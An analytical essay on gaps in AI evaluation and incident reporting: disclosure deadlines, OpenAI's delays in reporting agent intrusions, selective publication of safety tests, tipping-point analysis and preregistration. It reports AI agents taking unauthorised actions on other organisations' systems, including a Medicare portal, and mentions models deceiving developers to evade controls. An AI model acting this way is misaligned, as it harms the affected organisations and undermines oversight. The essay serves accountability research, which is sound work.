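A completed experiment avoids the problem because the researchers know how many runs they made and what happened in each. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that a UK AI Security Institute study found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This rate applies to the tested conditions and does not measure how many intrusions occurred at the companies.

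### Legal deadlines

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions for comparing reporting systems, including the policy goal. The main goal of the laws in the next table is to inform authorities.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | How soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
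| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models report similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Annual reports by the office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", which the voluntary code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish each report |
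| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish each report |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not start until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

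Most of the intrusions in 2026 may fall outside these rules. SB 53 covers a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In Europe, the code of practice allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories. The AI Act is also aimed at models on the EU market, while the agent that entered the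 Medicare portal ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. If New York's rule had applied to the Medicare case and OpenAI had established the facts on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 57 days after the intrusion. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due 69 days after the intrusion. Even New York's stricter deadline would have shortened the 83-day delay by less than a third.

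OpenAI set voluntary disclosure targets on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases have no fixed deadline. Tom's Hardware says these include cases affecting third parties, for which OpenAI promises only a first notice "as soon as possible". The targets therefore don't apply to most intrusions into other organisations' systems.

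### Late discovery, investigation or reluctance

A long delay does not by itself show that a developer was reluctant to disclose an incident. In the Medicare case, the 97 days fall into three parts:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the public announcement | About 14 days |

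OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of runs, so late discovery could well explain the first part of the delay. The government was largely responsible for the last part. Services Australia did not read OpenAI's email until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Reluctance could explain only the middle part of the delay, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking before reporting is reasonable, since a false report wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability five days after OpenAI's email, so an early warning would have been useful while OpenAI kept investigating. Diário de Notícias' *OpenAI admite falha após IA aceder a plataformas do Governo australiano*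 reports that OpenAI later accepted that it should have told the authorities sooner.

Some delays come from the way a company publishes. OpenAI said it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It published six cases with its framework on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August for some of them, so their delays were 114, 69 and 38 days. Because OpenAI published all six on the same day, the shorter delays for later discoveries don't show that disclosure became faster. One of the six events dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

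The wiki case is harder to explain by late discovery or a long investigation. NDTV, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI's stated reason, which may be sincere, concerns how it classified the event, so what the public could learn depended on the company's own definitions. OpenAI also acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after others had reported it.

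Developers also have some control over how late they discover an incident, because they decide how closely to monitor their agents. According to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A company that monitors less closely will find incidents later, and it can still truthfully say that it reported them soon after discovery.

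Developers could make these explanations easier to check by publishing the date of each intrusion, the date they discovered it and the date they told the affected organisation. Analysts could then see whether better monitoring had shortened the time to discovery, and whether a legal deadline had shortened the time from discovery to notification.

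## Telling a hard measurement from an unflattering one

The nine cases differ in who caused the gap and in whether anyone still holds the missing data.

| Case | What went missing | Who decided | Stated reason | Do the data exist unpublished? | Likely bias | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Upper limits for the strongest models, and any value for some | METR | Too few long tasks | No, the tasks could not measure them | Progress looks too slow | Censored regression, and linking the old and new tasks |
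| METR's developer trial | Tasks and people that depend on AI | The developers taking part | Unwillingness to work without AI | No | AI looks less useful | Bounds |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's later scores | OpenAI | Faulty tasks and contamination | Unknown | Unclear, because the faults pull both ways | Removing faulty tasks, then linking |
| Launch posts and Chatbot Arena | Omitted tests and private versions | AI developers | Usually none | Often | Models look too capable | Subtracting the gain from luck, and outside reruns |
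| System cards | Some safety tests and their details | AI developers | Saturation, security or confidentiality | Often | Models look too safe, if bad results are the ones missing | Following each test from card to card |
| CAISI's assessments | Most government test results | Reportedly, White House officials | National security | Yes | AI looks less dangerous, if officials hide the strongest results | Linking to British tests, for cyber capability only |
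| Incident databases | Events outside the news | Nobody in particular | None | Partly, in company and official files | Counts too low, trend unclear | Capture–recapture with a list that doesn't rely on the press |
| Crash reports | Minor crashes since June 2025 | NHTSA | Less paperwork | Mostly, in company records | Growth looks too small | Recounting old crashes under the new rule |
| Intrusions by AI agents | Recent and undisclosed cases | AI developers | Investigation, or not a security incident | Yes | Recent months look quiet | Adjusting for reporting delay |

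A duty to publish would help only where the data exist. It could fill gaps in system cards or the record of intrusions, but not in METR's trial, because nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld.

### Clues to the reason for a gap

Outsiders seldom have documents showing why a publisher stopped a series, but they can look for clues in the publisher's actions. The reason matters because it suggests what the missing values look like.

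A publisher that announces a change before the next results exist can't be reacting to them. NHTSA's amended order applied to crashes that had not yet happened. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, developers could see the scores of all their private versions before choosing which one to release. Timing is weaker evidence when the publisher could predict the next result. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework two months after rating GPT-4.5 "medium", and outsiders don't know whether it had already tested its next model.

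It also helps to check whose results disappear. OpenAI's objections to SWE-bench Verified applied to every developer's scores, including those of its own GPT-5.2, whereas a developer that keeps its weaker versions off Chatbot Arena hides only its own results. But a company that is behind on a benchmark can also gain when everyone stops using it. Anthropic held the record on SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI's objections don't rule out a competitive motive. They would be stronger evidence of a real measurement problem if Anthropic had made them.

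A publisher that wants readers to follow a trend has reason to replace a measure it drops and to run the old and new measures together for a while. In January 2026, METR ran 14 models on both its old and new tasks, so readers could see how much the change moved the estimates. OpenAI offered no comparable measure when it dropped its persuasion ratings.

The lack of an overlap is weaker evidence, because overlaps cost money and publishers with purely technical reasons may skip them too. NHTSA switched rules overnight, and making companies file under both would have added to the paperwork it was trying to cut. If 30% of publishers with a purely technical reason provide an overlap, but only 5% of those avoiding bad results do, an overlap multiplies the odds of a technical reason by six. The lack of one multiplies the odds that the publisher is avoiding bad results by only 95/70, or about 1.4.

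If a publisher says a result is too noisy or too sensitive to release, readers can check whether it releases favorable results that are just as noisy or sensitive. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, and it published both the lowest and the highest.

CAISI's record is harder to interpret. Despite the stated security concerns, its report on GLM-5.2 included cyber scores for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores showed a large American lead, and officials may have been more willing to release them because they were flattering. Officials may also have seen little harm in releasing them, since Anthropic had already published a system card for the model.

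### Tipping-point analysis

An analyst can often use a tipping-point analysis to calculate how bad the missing values would have to be to change the conclusion, without determining why they are missing. Eriksson (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, recommends this for medical registries, where patients may stop returning questionnaires because their health has got worse.

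The analyst first predicts the missing answers from the recorded data, as if they were missing at random. The analyst then lowers the predictions by an amount δ and repeats the analysis with larger and larger values of δ. The tipping point, δ*, is the value at which the conclusion changes, for example because the treatment no longer seems to help. Finally, the analyst judges whether the missing answers could plausibly be that much worse than predicted.

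Here is an invented example. An old AI model's system card reports 20 safety tests, on which the model refused 90% of harmful requests on average. The new model's card reports only 15 of these tests, with an average of 94%. If the new model's average on the five missing tests is δ points lower than on the others, its average over all 20 is:

94 − (5/20) × δ

| Assumed shortfall δ | Average on the 5 missing tests | Average on all 20 tests |
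|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 94% | 94% |
| 8 points | 86% | 92% |
| 16 points | 78% | 90% |
| 24 points | 70% | 88% |

The improvement disappears at a shortfall of 16 points, or an average of 78% on the missing tests. If the old model scored 90% on those five tests, the new model would have to score 12 points lower. If no result in the developer's earlier cards fell by more than 5 points from one model to the next, a drop that large is unlikely and the improvement is probably real.

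Suppose the new card omits 10 tests instead of 5. The tipping point is the 4-point improvement divided by the missing share of one half, or 8 points. An average of 86% on the missing tests would cancel the improvement. That is only 4 points below the old model's score, so the improvement is in doubt.

The 5-point yardstick could be too small, because the developer may have withheld larger falls in the past. Reruns by outsiders would provide a better yardstick. If the old card also has gaps, the analyst needs to vary the assumptions about both models. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that researchers in two recent drug trials used such two-way analyses. In simple cases like this one, the analyst can solve an equation for the tipping point instead of trying one value after another. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative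 and non-informative missingness* shows how to do this for more complex estimates.

The same missing data can threaten one conclusion and leave another intact. In METR's follow-up trial, TFD estimated that AI saved developers 6% of their time. Suppose half of all tasks were missing and there was no random error. The claim that AI saves time would then be false only if AI slowed developers by at least 6% on the missing tasks. That is unlikely, because developers withheld tasks that they wanted to do with AI. The claim that AI saves less than 10% would be false if AI saved at least 14% on the missing tasks, which is plausible.

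For other conclusions, nobody knows whether the tipping point is plausible. For example, if AI use tripled in 2025, a drop of about half in the AI Incident Database's coverage would account for the entire apparent fall in harm per use. Nobody has measured the database's coverage well enough to rule out such a drop.

Eriksson simulated 8,000 patients whose health was scored from 0 to 100. The apparent benefit of a weak treatment disappeared when δ reached 7.2 points, while a stronger treatment's benefit lasted until 30.5. In this example, Eriksson treats a result as stable if the benefit disappears only at a δ above 10, but advises researchers to set the limit according to the smallest difference that matters to patients. Few researchers in this field use tipping-point analysis. None of the 61 registry studies Eriksson examined, all of which discussed missing data, reported one.

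### What the drug regulator's files revealed

A register of planned studies can replace some of these assumptions with data. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles on antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA receives the plans before the trials start, so companies can't hide a trial from the FDA or change its main outcome afterwards.

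The files covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients:

| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, but the FDA considered 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective overall, with a range of 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

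A list of trials alone would not have been enough to correct the record. A reader who knew only that 23 trials were missing would have put the share of positive trials between 65% (if all 23 had failed) and 96% (if all had succeeded). The true figure, 51%, is below this range because journals had presented 11 unsuccessful trials as positive. A reader who also knew each trial's planned outcome could have reclassified those 11 and put the share between 50% and 81%. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which added 31 trials of newer drugs, describes how researchers turned some negative trials into positive ones by omitting unfavourable outcomes or replacing the main outcome with a secondary one.

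Even with the FDA's files, the 2008 study could not determine whether researchers and companies had failed to submit the negative results or journals had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, by the new study's count. Publication inflated the standardised effect by 0.05 for the newer drugs and 0.10 for the older ones. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared.

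During this period, medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to register them and report the results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have brought about much of it anyway.

### Registering AI evaluations in advance

A register of AI evaluations would need to contain what the FDA's files do: a list of tests, the planned scoring and the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. It proposes that, before deciding whether to deploy a model, developers register the kinds of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. For example, a developer needs about 3,000 independent attempts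 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If it registers that number and later reports 500, readers can see the shortfall.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes such registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. It also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolding on safety, so a developer that chooses the method after seeing the answers can greatly influence the result.

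In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as independent confirmation.

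In her template, Vaccaro asks researchers to register the exact model version, prompts and rules for excluding answers, and to disclose how many prompts they had already tried. She also lets them make decisions in stages if they state the rule in advance, for example that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. AI developers could set a similar rule for a benchmark on which scores are near the maximum. Readers would then know that the developer had not made up the reason for switching after seeing a disappointing score.

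The main weakness of registration is that a developer can run a test in private and register it only if the result is good. This is harder with a drug trial, which takes months and involves hundreds of patients, than with a test that a computer finishes overnight. Some economists have argued that registration achieves little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need it more, because researchers can try so many versions. She concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie about earlier attempts, but says a dated record makes this riskier. Her argument is convincing for researchers who fool themselves by trying many versions, but less so for a company that means to deceive, because outsiders would need access to its logs to catch it.

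According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers report that registration can also increase stress and lengthen projects, though on the whole they recommend it. On security, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that a register shouldn't bind researchers to publish dangerous results, and that silence after registration could itself reveal something. If a developer registers a test of whether a model can help build a weapon and then publishes nothing, readers may guess the result.

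### Publish or explain

A publish-or-explain rule would require a developer's new system card to include, for every test in the previous card, either a result or a reason for leaving it out. This would make gaps visible even if the developer had good reason to withhold the score.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly makes openness the default and lists material that evaluators may need to withhold, such as dangerous questions, methods for defeating safeguards and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators who keep a dataset private should still explain how they made and checked it. The guidance also suggests giving trusted bodies more detail than the public.

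*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes requiring developers to report a model's risks before they add safeguards. It found that companies rarely report results both with and without safeguards. A developer that reported results without safeguards for one model and with safeguards for the next could make the second model look safer even if it were more dangerous.

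A developer could still cite confidentiality for every omission. An outsider who has seen the withheld result can check whether that reason holds, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. Companies could choose overly friendly outsiders, though Cotra thinks published evidence reduces that risk. Readers still have to trust the outsider's judgement about anything that remains unpublished.

### Retiring a benchmark on schedule

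*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that creators plan a benchmark's retirement when they publish it. Reasons to retire one include scores near the maximum, contamination and a high rate of errors in the answers. A retirement notice would state the reason and timetable, name an alternative if there is one and explain how to interpret old scores. If a benchmark's creators had abandoned it, a government agency or industry panel could retire it. Developers could appeal, which would offer some protection against an agency that retired a test because it disliked the results.

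OpenAI's announcement about SWE-bench Verified gave detailed reasons for the switch and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it gave no method for converting old scores. The recommendation also came too early. Critics published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's faults the next day, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later. Public review before the switch could have prevented this.

San Joaquin and colleagues point out that evaluators can run a new benchmark immediately on models already tested on the old one, because the models don't have to be trained on it. This overlap requires the older models to be available, and developers withdraw old models, so evaluators would do better to run both benchmarks before a planned retirement. They would also do better to include weak models as well as strong ones, so that they can estimate the new test's slope.

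San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for retiring a benchmark, so publishers could still choose when to stop. Companies also have little commercial reason to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good.

### Templates and legal duties

Reporting templates such as the STREAM checklist from McCaslin and colleagues mainly improve how developers describe the tests they choose to report. In the *Audit Cards* template from Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), evaluators also state whether and when they will repeat a test and what would make its result out of date. With those answers on record, a missing repeat would be easy to notice.

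Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered nine topics, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored lowest, at 0.15, on how the developer had selected and paid the evaluators. Readers need this information to judge whether an evaluator had a reason to omit bad results.

Templates also take time to fill in. Reuel and colleagues reduce the work by collecting information automatically from existing sources, but for the median benchmark, those sources contained only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Their system also leaves out most decisions made before a test, because published documents seldom mention them.

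A law can compel companies to report when they would ignore a template, but only if someone enforces it. Turner and colleagues report that by 2022 the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law on drug trials. Most of the new AI incident laws set deadlines for telling authorities, not the public. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is closer to the medical model because the agency publishes the reports, but it was able to narrow the reporting requirement in 2025, which broke the continuity of the data.

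If a law required developers to file their planned tests and results with a government agency, the agency could keep them from the public, as the White House did with its testing framework. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish the list of tests, even when some results stay secret.

### The risk of less testing

Requiring developers to publish every test result could discourage them from running tests they expect their models to fail. Even the developers would then lack those results.

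Suppose a developer that can keep its results private runs 20 tests, finds five serious problems and publishes none of them. Under a duty to publish, it runs only 14 tests, finds one of the five problems and publishes it. The public learns of one more problem, but the developer can fix only that one instead of all five. Crash reporting already gives carmakers a similar reason to monitor their cars less closely.

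The antidepressant studies can't show how serious this risk is for AI, because drug companies have to run trials to get approval. American AI developers can release a model without comparable approval, so they can choose not to test it.

Lawmakers could limit the problem by requiring developers to run a minimum set of tests and publish the results. To protect exploratory testing, developers would remain free to investigate other risks in private. That testing might produce the most alarming discoveries, so developers would also need to report serious findings confidentially to an authority.

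A fixed set of required tests would also give developers a target to train for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access. These bodies would need money to write new questions as models improve and old questions leak.
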